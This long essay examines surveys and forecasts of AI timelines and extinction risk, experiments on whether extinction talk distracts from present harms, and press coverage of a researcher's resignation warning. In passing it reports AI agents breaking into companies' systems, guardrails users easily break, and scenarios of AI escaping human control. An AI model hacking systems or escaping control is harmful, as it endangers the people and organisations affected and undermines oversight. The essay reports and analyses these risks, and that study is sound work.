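Reporters often quote surveys of AI researchers, which at least record the views of many people, not only the most famous. The best-known series began in 2016 under Katja Grace of AI Impacts. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

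| Survey year | Replies | Response rate | Even chance of machines that do every task better | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |

The expected date for human-level AI barely moved in six years, then came 13 years closer in just over one, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. A separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), fits this pattern. Newly contacted researchers gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2060. Those who had also answered in 2016 moved their date back from 2062 to 2076, so if anything they were becoming less impressed with AI before the period of rapid progress.

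Forecasts for particular tasks also sometimes moved later. Grace and colleagues compared answers about 18 tasks from their 2016 survey with later answers, and found that researchers now expected 15 of the tasks to be achieved later than before. Researchers also expected truck driving to be automated later. A reporter who wrote in early 2024 that experts kept moving their predictions earlier would have been right about the previous year but wrong about much of the previous seven.

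The researchers were especially wrong about mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for a top journal, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Three years later, AI helped to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. The researchers had expected a robot to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, ten years before AI solved such a problem, but the mathematics came first.

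### How the question changes the answer

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The answers gave an even chance by 2116, compared with 2047 for every *task*. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. Yet the two dates were 69 years apart, and the earlier surveys also had a gap of more than sixty years.

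Nobody knows why researchers gave later dates when the question was about occupations. Before answering it, they had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and the examples may have made automation seem harder. A journalist could truthfully report either that researchers expect machines to outdo us at everything by 2047 or that they don't expect machines to be able to do all our jobs until the next century.

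The format of a question also affects the forecast. Researchers asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% put that point 17 years away, while the answers of those asked how likely it was within 10, 20 and 50 years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

The answers about extinction were odder. Some respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning loss of control seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

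Grace and colleagues also describe an experiment by other researchers in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers than most people, but a median estimate of 5% from them is still only a rough guess.

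### Who answered

Only 15% of the people the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, so critics suspect that those most worried about AI were the most likely to reply. In *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey, Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because of the extinction questions. Another large survey of AI researchers, with more respondents, had a response rate of 4%.

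Her best evidence comes from people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median for extinction or something similar was also 5%, so committed worriers can't have produced that figure. But this also weakens her defence, because it means many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. They may still be right, but knowing how to build models doesn't make them experts on how a civilisation ends.

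In the 2023 survey, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Even if everyone who didn't reply thought the chance was zero, these respondents would be nearly 9% of all the researchers contacted, or more than 1,500 people. So the survey refutes the claim that nobody in the field takes the danger seriously, but it can't prove that most of the field does, because we don't know what the people who didn't reply think.

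Many researchers in the survey were also both optimistic and worried. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. "Most AI researchers are optimistic" and "most AI researchers see a real chance of catastrophe" are therefore both fair summaries.

### Newer estimates of danger

Grace's team ran another round in 2024, but had not published the results when she wrote her defence. More recent figures come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel in May and June how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's people within five years of its start. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if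 AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) seems much more alarming. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views. The 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. By contrast, the panel's experts put the chance of the catastrophe they were asked about at no more than 1% by that date, even if progress is rapid.

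Most of this difference probably comes from the word "catastrophe". The Delphi study gave a financial loss of more than $100 billion as one example, and Hurricane Katrina caused a loss that large in 2005. The panel defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 800 million people. For a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the panel's median expert thought there was a 62% chance by 2050. If a reporter prints any of these percentages without its definition, readers can't tell how serious an event it refers to.

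### The end of 2026

In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index. They gave AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and game design, and counted how often reviewers judged the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. In November 2026 Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" reported scores of 41.3% for Fable and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A sceptic who wrote in October 2025 that AI could do almost no freelance projects was correct, but the same claim would have been wrong 13 months later, when the best score was more than 16 times as high. Fable still fails on nearly 59% of the projects, so freelancers aren't obsolete.

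Forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update". All its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported that month in "'I was seriously wrong'".

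The expert panel was far more cautious in the spring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' date assumed that AGI would arrive before 2100, which they gave only an 80% chance. Their forecasts therefore imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%).

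Different definitions don't explain the disagreement. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on most non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The AI Futures Project's definition sounds harder to meet, because the AI must beat top experts at virtually everything, yet the group expects it decades sooner.

One near-term forecast suggests that the panel was too cautious. METR also measures the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, and the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The same experts did not expect the record to reach 8 hours until 2030. If it doubled every six months from May, it would reach 8 hours in about January 2027. But the trend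 may not hold, and a model that can finish an eight-hour programming task may not be able to do other jobs.

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they argue that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects on society, and they see a large and growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Driverless cars and radiology support the claim about pace, because in both fields the software could do impressive things years before it changed many people's jobs.

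AI's remaining failures are also strange. In "Humanity's First Exam", Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. They built the set from questions that some model had already got wrong, but the five best models still answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try. When a model had to answer correctly on every attempt and every slightly different version of a question, the average fell to 86%. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception.

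Casey Newton complained that sceptics focus on the floor of AI's abilities. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the ceiling and obscure the floor. Which one matters depends on the job. A mathematician can let a model fail a hundred times and keep the one proof that a computer accepts, but a hospital pharmacist can't do that with doses. If a model gets 97% of easy questions right and its errors are independent, it has only about a 54% chance of answering twenty in a row correctly.

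### The predictions nobody remembers

Hinton's remark about radiologists is famous because it was bold and wrong. People also remember a few bold predictions that came true, but they forget modest ones, so well-known predictions are a poor guide to how good forecasters are. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 20% chance, and 20 of them happen. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a critic could make her look unreliable by listing only the 80 events that didn't happen.

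In "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That is suspicious, because human-level AI can't have been about 20 years away in both 1960 and 2000. The pattern suggests that many forecasters chose a date near enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to hold them to it. It shows that the dates were unreliable, but not that AI is always distant, because people who keep predicting "20 years" will eventually be right.

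Luke Muehlhauser's "What should we learn from past AI forecasts?" (2016), written for Open Philanthropy, corrects the popular belief that experts have promised thinking machines in every decade. He found that excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate even the excitement of that period. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon. A second boom in the early 1980s was mostly about useful programs for narrow tasks. If Muehlhauser is right, someone who dismisses today's forecasts because "they always say that" has the history partly wrong.

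The fairest way to judge forecasters is to record all the questions in advance and score every answer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey taken before the results were known and found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the group underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI. These forecasters expected human-level AI early, with a median of 2030, so their accuracy on the 2025 tests is evidence against the idea that people with short timelines are simply carried away. But this was only one year, and predicting 2025 benchmark scores accurately doesn't show that the 2030 forecast is right.

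Cautious forecasters did worse on an earlier test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, in which a quarter of the experts said 81% and another quarter only 30%. If the organisers accept the Riemann proof as AI's work, the first group scores 0.04 and the second 0.49. The second group had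 allowed for being wrong, so it does better than someone who said 0%, who would score 1, the worst possible.

Whether a forecast counts as correct depends on its exact wording. The panel on AI risks gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. A newspaper could still reasonably have reported that the prediction had come true within the week, though the scorekeepers could reasonably have disagreed.

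### Capability and catastrophe

People who predicted rapid AI progress have earned some trust on that subject. Many of them also predict disaster, but the trust doesn't automatically extend to that prediction. It also depends on whether a powerful AI would kill humanity or leave it helpless, which progress in mathematics doesn't test.

A worried forecaster and a calm one might both give powerful AI an even chance of arriving by 2030. The worried one thinks such AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, so her overall estimate is 10%. The calm one thinks 2%, so his is 1%. If the AI arrives, both should double their estimates, to 20% and 2%, but they would still disagree by a factor of ten, and neither would have been proved right about the danger.

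In this example, those who lose the argument were calm only because they thought powerful AI was far away. Acemoglu's 2021 advice to stop worrying about superintelligence rested partly on that belief. Rapid progress removes that reason for calm but not others, such as a belief that engineers will learn to control the systems.

Real forecasts show the same separation. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their forecast for human-level AI 13 years earlier, but their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored its 2022 tournament, it found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk.

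Some estimates of extinction risk can't be scored even in principle. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If governments act and everyone survives, the outcome won't show whether he was right. The condition doesn't make his forecast dishonest, since a person who wants governments to act should say what he expects if they don't.

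Forecasts of smaller disasters can be checked sooner. If AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the panel's experts put the chance that it will happen by 2031 at one in four, and by 2035 at one in two. They thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. Forecasts like these could give both people who worry about AI and people who don't a track record on predicting harm, which neither group has yet.

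## What talk of extinction does to readers

Even an accurate warning about extinction could do harm if it made people forget the problems AI is already causing. In 2017 a reader asked Lipton what was so bad about misinformation. Lipton replied on Approximately Correct that people "focus on the wrong problems", such as sentient machines, and overlook algorithms that discriminate, jobs lost to automation, and recommendation software designed only to get clicks.

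Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes about what she calls "AI panic", makes the same charge. In April 2023 she announced a podcast appearance under the title "AI doomers are distracting us from the real problems" (Weiss-Blatt 2023). Her later Freethink article, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, argues that the press offers a choice between utopia and apocalypse and gives too little attention to everything in between. To show that doom attracts readers, she cites a Guardian writer whose piece on AI's worst cases drew five times as many readers as its companion on the best cases. But supporting the charge of distraction would require comparing the worst-case piece with one about, say, biased hiring software, because people who prefer reading about the worst cases over the best may still want to read about their own jobs.

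Talk of extinction could draw readers' worry, newspaper coverage or legislators' time away from present harms, and it could affect one of these without the others. For example, voters might keep worrying about their jobs while their parliament spends a year on superintelligence.

### Tea, coffee and worry

In his Astral Codex Ten post on worrying, Scott Alexander asked whether concern about near-term AI risks and concern about long-term ones are substitutes or complements. Economists call two goods substitutes if getting more of one makes people want less of the other, as with tea and coffee. Printers and ink are complements, because someone who buys a printer wants more ink.

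He looked for other cases of people treating worries as substitutes and found hardly any. Nobody tells the public to stop worrying about nuclear war because of the civil war in Ethiopia, or to forget about pandemic preparedness because people are dying of pneumonia now. The exceptions he could think of were mostly partisan, as when someone tells opponents of abortion to care about newborns' health instead. He thought it would be strange if the two kinds of AI risk were the only substitutes "in the entire intellectual universe".

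This is a good reason not to assume that worrying about one problem makes people worry less about another. But it relies on which arguments sound odd, and people may avoid a true argument out of politeness. Alexander himself suggests that supporters of different causes may have a gentleman's agreement not to attack one another. He also plays down the competition for newspaper space, comparing it to how vineyards and space programmes compete for land and labour. That seems right for a newspaper as a whole, but not for its only AI reporter, who can't investigate a benefits algorithm in a week spent on a book about AI doom.

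### Three experiments on readers

The best evidence about readers comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

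Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four main groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another saw five about immediate harms, and a third saw five about benefits. The control group saw none. The headlines came from real articles, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

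In the first experiment, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so the second experiment asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact. The third used all three measures. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

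| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not moving. So the headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they changed the ratings of immediate harms at all, they mostly raised them, as Alexander would have predicted.

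The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which is what the distraction claim predicts. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all were false, three or four would be expected to look significant by chance. After the correction, the fall just missed the usual threshold for significance. In June the rating rose slightly, though the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two experiments is a fall of about 0.16, which could be due to chance.

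In the May experiment, each person rated one randomly chosen statement for each kind of outcome, while in the June experiment everyone rated all the statements. The May ratings may therefore be less precise, because they depended partly on which statement each person saw. Together, the results rule out a large drop in concern soon after reading, but not a small one.

### What five headlines can't settle

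Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but gave the two about the same rating for impact. The similar impact ratings are probably due to the scale, which stops at 10, rather than a belief that the end of humanity is about as serious as job losses and misinformation. A person who has given 9 to mass unemployment has almost no room to rate extinction higher.

The ratings also don't make people choose between dangers, since a person can give every one a 10. Attention is limited, so a better test would force a choice, for example by having people divide 100 hours of parliamentary debate among several harms. Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rank risks in the earlier experiments, but their article concentrates on the ratings. And because the survey named each harm, it couldn't show which harms people would have thought of by themselves. Asking "What worries you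 about AI?" before mentioning any harm would come closer to measuring what Lipton meant by overlooking a problem.

By 2024 many participants, including those in the control group, had probably already read about AI and extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines. If a year of such coverage had already changed their priorities, it would have done so in every group. Hoes described the finding carefully in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

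No outside team seems to have repeated the experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, still calls the question contested. A commenter on *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* pointed out that the result also doesn't show whether reading about bias and unemployment makes people worry less about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's data could help answer that, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms.

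### Longer exposure and other warnings

More intense exposure can change people's views much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and debate at Harvard in March about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

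The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the topic of extinction, and there was no comparison group. The survey also didn't ask about discrimination or jobs, so the audience could have left more worried about those too. But the survey suggests that the small effects in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments may have more to do with headlines than with the subject.

Greater worry doesn't necessarily change what people want from government. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people dates ranging from 2026 to 2060 for the arrival of AI that could transform the economy. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier dates made people slightly more worried about their work but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets.

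Some campaigners think warning of extinction is a poor way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for advocacy and campaign groups that want to mobilise the public, so they have a reason to find out which messages work. If they are right, talk of extinction is unlikely to distract readers from the threat to their jobs. According to Reletter's listing, *AI PANIC*, Weiss-Blatt's own newsletter ran the headline "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings distract the public, though they could still distract politicians.

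There is little research on other kinds of AI news. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, of which about 12% used survey experiments. Almost none of the empirical work dealt with AGI. One study it describes found that people who consumed technology news or science fiction were more supportive of AI-generated art and also more worried about its effects on society. News consumption can therefore go with both hope and fear, which a single score for how positive people feel about AI could miss.

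### Column inches

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) come closest to measuring what the press prints about different harms in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They collected articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, then used a language model to find 12,385 that reported a harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. One article could report harms in several categories.

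Of the 7,893 American articles, 37% covered economic, social or environmental harms and 31% covered malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 20%, as did failures and limitations of AI systems. The latter category includes extinction, but also chatbots with guardrails that users can easily break. Extinction from AI escaping human control therefore probably appeared in well under a fifth of the articles, which is evidence against the claim that the press writes about little else.

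The sample omits articles behind paywalls, which Allaham and colleagues couldn't collect. They also counted a Time cover story and a short item on a local news site as one article each, though the cover probably has far more influence on what people talk about. The categories are also broad. Right-wing American outlets wrote about discrimination more often than left-wing ones, in 36% of their articles compared with 25%, but some of what they reported was bias against conservatives, which is probably not what Lipton had in mind.

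These shares also can't show whether stories about extinction replaced others. Suppose a newspaper publishes 50 articles about AI one year, including 10 about discrimination, and 400 the next, including 40 about discrimination. The share falls from 20% to 10%, but the number of articles about discrimination quadruples. To show displacement, a researcher would have to find that outlets published fewer articles about present harms than they would have without the extinction stories. A researcher could test this by checking whether reporters dropped stories they had already planned in weeks when a famous scientist happened to issue a warning.

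### Legislators' time

A legislature has limited hours for debates and hearings, so talk of extinction could more plausibly displace present harms there than in readers' minds. In 2023 Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Techdirt, accepted that long-term concerns were valid but said people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" them to divert attention from present harms. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes his later admission that he was wrong, both about individual opinion and about the coalitions that influence policy. He said the camps focused on long-term risks and on present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts despite their reluctance to work together.

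His example was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. It came five months after leading scientists and executives had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, but it also dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs. Days later, the British government's AI Safety Summit gave less attention to such harms. Three of its four discussions of risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and one was about democracy, rights and fairness. However, ministers might not have met at all to discuss democracy, rights and fairness alone.

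Legislators who hear about extinction don't always make it their priority. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material.

The clearest sign of a trade-off is the British AI Security Institute's move away from ethical questions. Leigh Phillips cited that move as a reason to take AI risk seriously. Staff who might have studied biased algorithms now study something else. But cyberattacks are also a present harm, and the institute may have moved because the models became better at hacking, regardless of press coverage.

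Alexander doubted in 2021 that money would move between the two causes. He argued that research on long-term risk depended on donors such as Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund, who would not switch to algorithmic bias if they lost interest in superintelligence. This argument is weaker for governments, which can move a budget from one AI programme to another. Private donors to the other cause don't seem to have lost interest. The Ford Foundation gave Timnit Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021, and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, soon after the first wave of extinction headlines.

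Nobody seems to have counted the hours that legislatures spend on each kind of risk, or the bills that failed for lack of time. Weiss-Blatt writes in Freethink that strict AI bills followed the doomsday headlines of 2023, but the bills also followed the release of ChatGPT. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a similar objection to the claim that talk of extinction increased investment in AI. ChatGPT could have caused the investment, which could then have led people to worry about extinction.

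### What opinion polls can't show

Earlier surveys found that few Americans expected AI to cause a catastrophe. In a 2019 survey described by Biały and colleagues, 34% thought advanced AI might be harmful and 12% feared catastrophic results. PsyPost's *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse according to new research* reports on a representative online sample surveyed by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. Most respondents did not have extreme expectations of doom, and respondents were generally positive about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. Opinion may have changed since then, because AI has changed quickly.

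If a newer poll found much more fear than an older one, that would not by itself show that the press had frightened people, because the two polls might have asked different questions. People can be concerned about something they don't expect to happen, so a question about concern may produce a higher figure than one about expectations even if nobody has changed their mind.

Americans have also had reasons to worry apart from the tone of the coverage. By September 2026, AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, and many people had used chatbots at work and could judge for themselves what the software might do to their jobs.

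A poll that also asked what people read could not show whether the news caused their worry. If 80% of frequent readers of AI news were worried, compared with 60% of everyone else, the news might have worried them, or they might have sought it out because they were already worried. Editors may also print more warnings because their readers are already anxious. To separate these explanations, researchers could pay a randomly chosen group to follow AI news for several months, then compare their worries about extinction, jobs and discrimination with those of people who weren't paid.

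## How to tell hype from a well-founded warning

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there, and before that at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In his posts he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

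Calcalist quoted him as writing that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but raced ahead because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

Less than an hour and a half after the first post, Evan Hubinger replied to the post about what AI's builders believe. He leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and he put the chance that AI would kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He confirmed the fear but did not endorse the accusation that the company was irresponsible, adding that Anthropic was "trying its best". He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

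### The coverage

Many reporters quoted Coxon and Hubinger accurately and went wrong only in shortening them. Fortune ran the Associated Press report under a headline about what Coxon saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", although according to the report the three years covered both companies. TMZ, a celebrity-news site, went much further and presented Coxon's statement about what could happen by a certain date as a countdown. Its *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026) promised to tell readers "just how much time we have left".

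CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* is subtly ambiguous. A 10% chance that AI *will* kill everyone is much worse than a 10% chance that it will become *able* to. Hubinger almost certainly meant the first, but his post was ambiguous too, because he gave the number right after a sentence about what AI could do. Some of the lurid material also came from Coxon himself, who said in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* that AI development "doesn't look that different" from the Terminator films.

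Some newsletters retold the story worse. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, said Hubinger was Coxon's boss, though the two worked on different things. He also wrote that AI is worse than the bomb because "Nobody has to decide anything", but Coxon's complaint was that people at two companies were deciding to race.

Other reporters were careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) had an alarming headline, but said that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", and that nobody was calling AI an imminent threat. Gaydio, a British radio station, reported Hubinger's qualification that "the risk from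 present models is low". He was worried about AI that builds smarter versions of itself. Anyone who reports his percentage should also explain which AI he meant, since many readers will otherwise think of the chatbot on their phone.

### The critics and their own mistakes

The most common attack on Coxon was that he had barely started his job. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that anyone could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Bode put Coxon's time there at four months: "Barely long enough to get a meaningful bead on the lunch menu".

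Both men left out Coxon's time at OpenAI. Marcus (2026) thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction but defended him on this point in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, counting about three years in the field, more than two of them at OpenAI. Accounts of his time at Anthropic are inconsistent. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, gives it as four months but also repeats a report that Coxon joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. A short stay does weaken his testimony about Anthropic in particular, but it matters less now that Hubinger, who still works there, has backed the central part of that testimony.

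Bode also wrote that Coxon's main concern was that software "has gone sentient". Coxon didn't mention sentience, the capacity to feel, in the posts that news outlets quoted. He wrote that AI systems would "soon be superhuman" and able to "hack anything", and a program could be both without feeling anything. Bode's better objection was that Coxon had given no evidence that software was about to kill everyone.

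Forlini (2026) made that objection properly in a Fortune commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. She complained that Coxon had shown no emails or screenshots, named no project that should stop, and described no occasion on which executives ignored a warning sign. She also quoted Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon was "not revealing non-public information". Her objection meets most of the standard for a specific critique, because Coxon could answer it by producing an example. It also adds detail to Hugh Linehan's complaint in the Irish Times that the coverage left readers short of answers.

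But Forlini went too far in saying that Coxon offered the public nothing to act on. According to paddo, Coxon's sixth post said that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". That is a policy, though far less detailed than a draft bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on something similar.

Critics can be sensational too. Hubinger made a forecast and admitted that his employer had no plan, but Newport's title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, turned the forecast into a threat. Ball called on people to challenge a story that he thinks the AI industry has imposed on them, but the story's origin doesn't determine whether it is true.

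Marcus sorted the thread's claims more carefully than most. He thought some of it was true and some speculative, that Coxon was in a position to speak about only some of it, and that the media too rarely make the distinction. He believed Coxon about the state of mind inside the two companies and found it alarming. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes an earlier post in which Marcus called Coxon's account "plausible", and takes him to mean that the danger is not implausible. In the quoted sentence, though, Marcus applied the word to Coxon's description of how people at the companies think.

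### Six questions to ask

Since hype is a claim that goes beyond its evidence, the way to detect it is to find out what the evidence is. These questions help:

1. Is there a primary document that readers can check?
2. What did the speaker observe, and what did the speaker infer?
3. Is there a mechanism, with steps that a critic can dispute one at a time?
4. Is there a date or a probability, and for exactly which event?
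5. Who disagrees, and at which step?
6. What would change the speaker's mind?

A warning can do badly on all six and still come true. The answers show how much a reader should rely on it now.

Coxon's and Hubinger's public posts are good primary sources for the claim that people who build AI are afraid of it. Coxon also claims that the companies behave irresponsibly, but he published no documents to support this, so readers have only his word for it. The lack of documents doesn't clear the companies, since employees who publish internal emails risk being sued.

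Sorting what the two men observed from what they inferred makes the thread look stronger in some places and weaker in others:

| Claim | How the speaker could know |
|---|---|
| Executives express more fear in private than to the press | Coxon says he heard them |
| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | It is Hubinger's job to know |
| AI will soon be able to "hack anything" | Coxon extended the progress he had seen |
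| AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Nobody has observed anything like it, so this is an inference |

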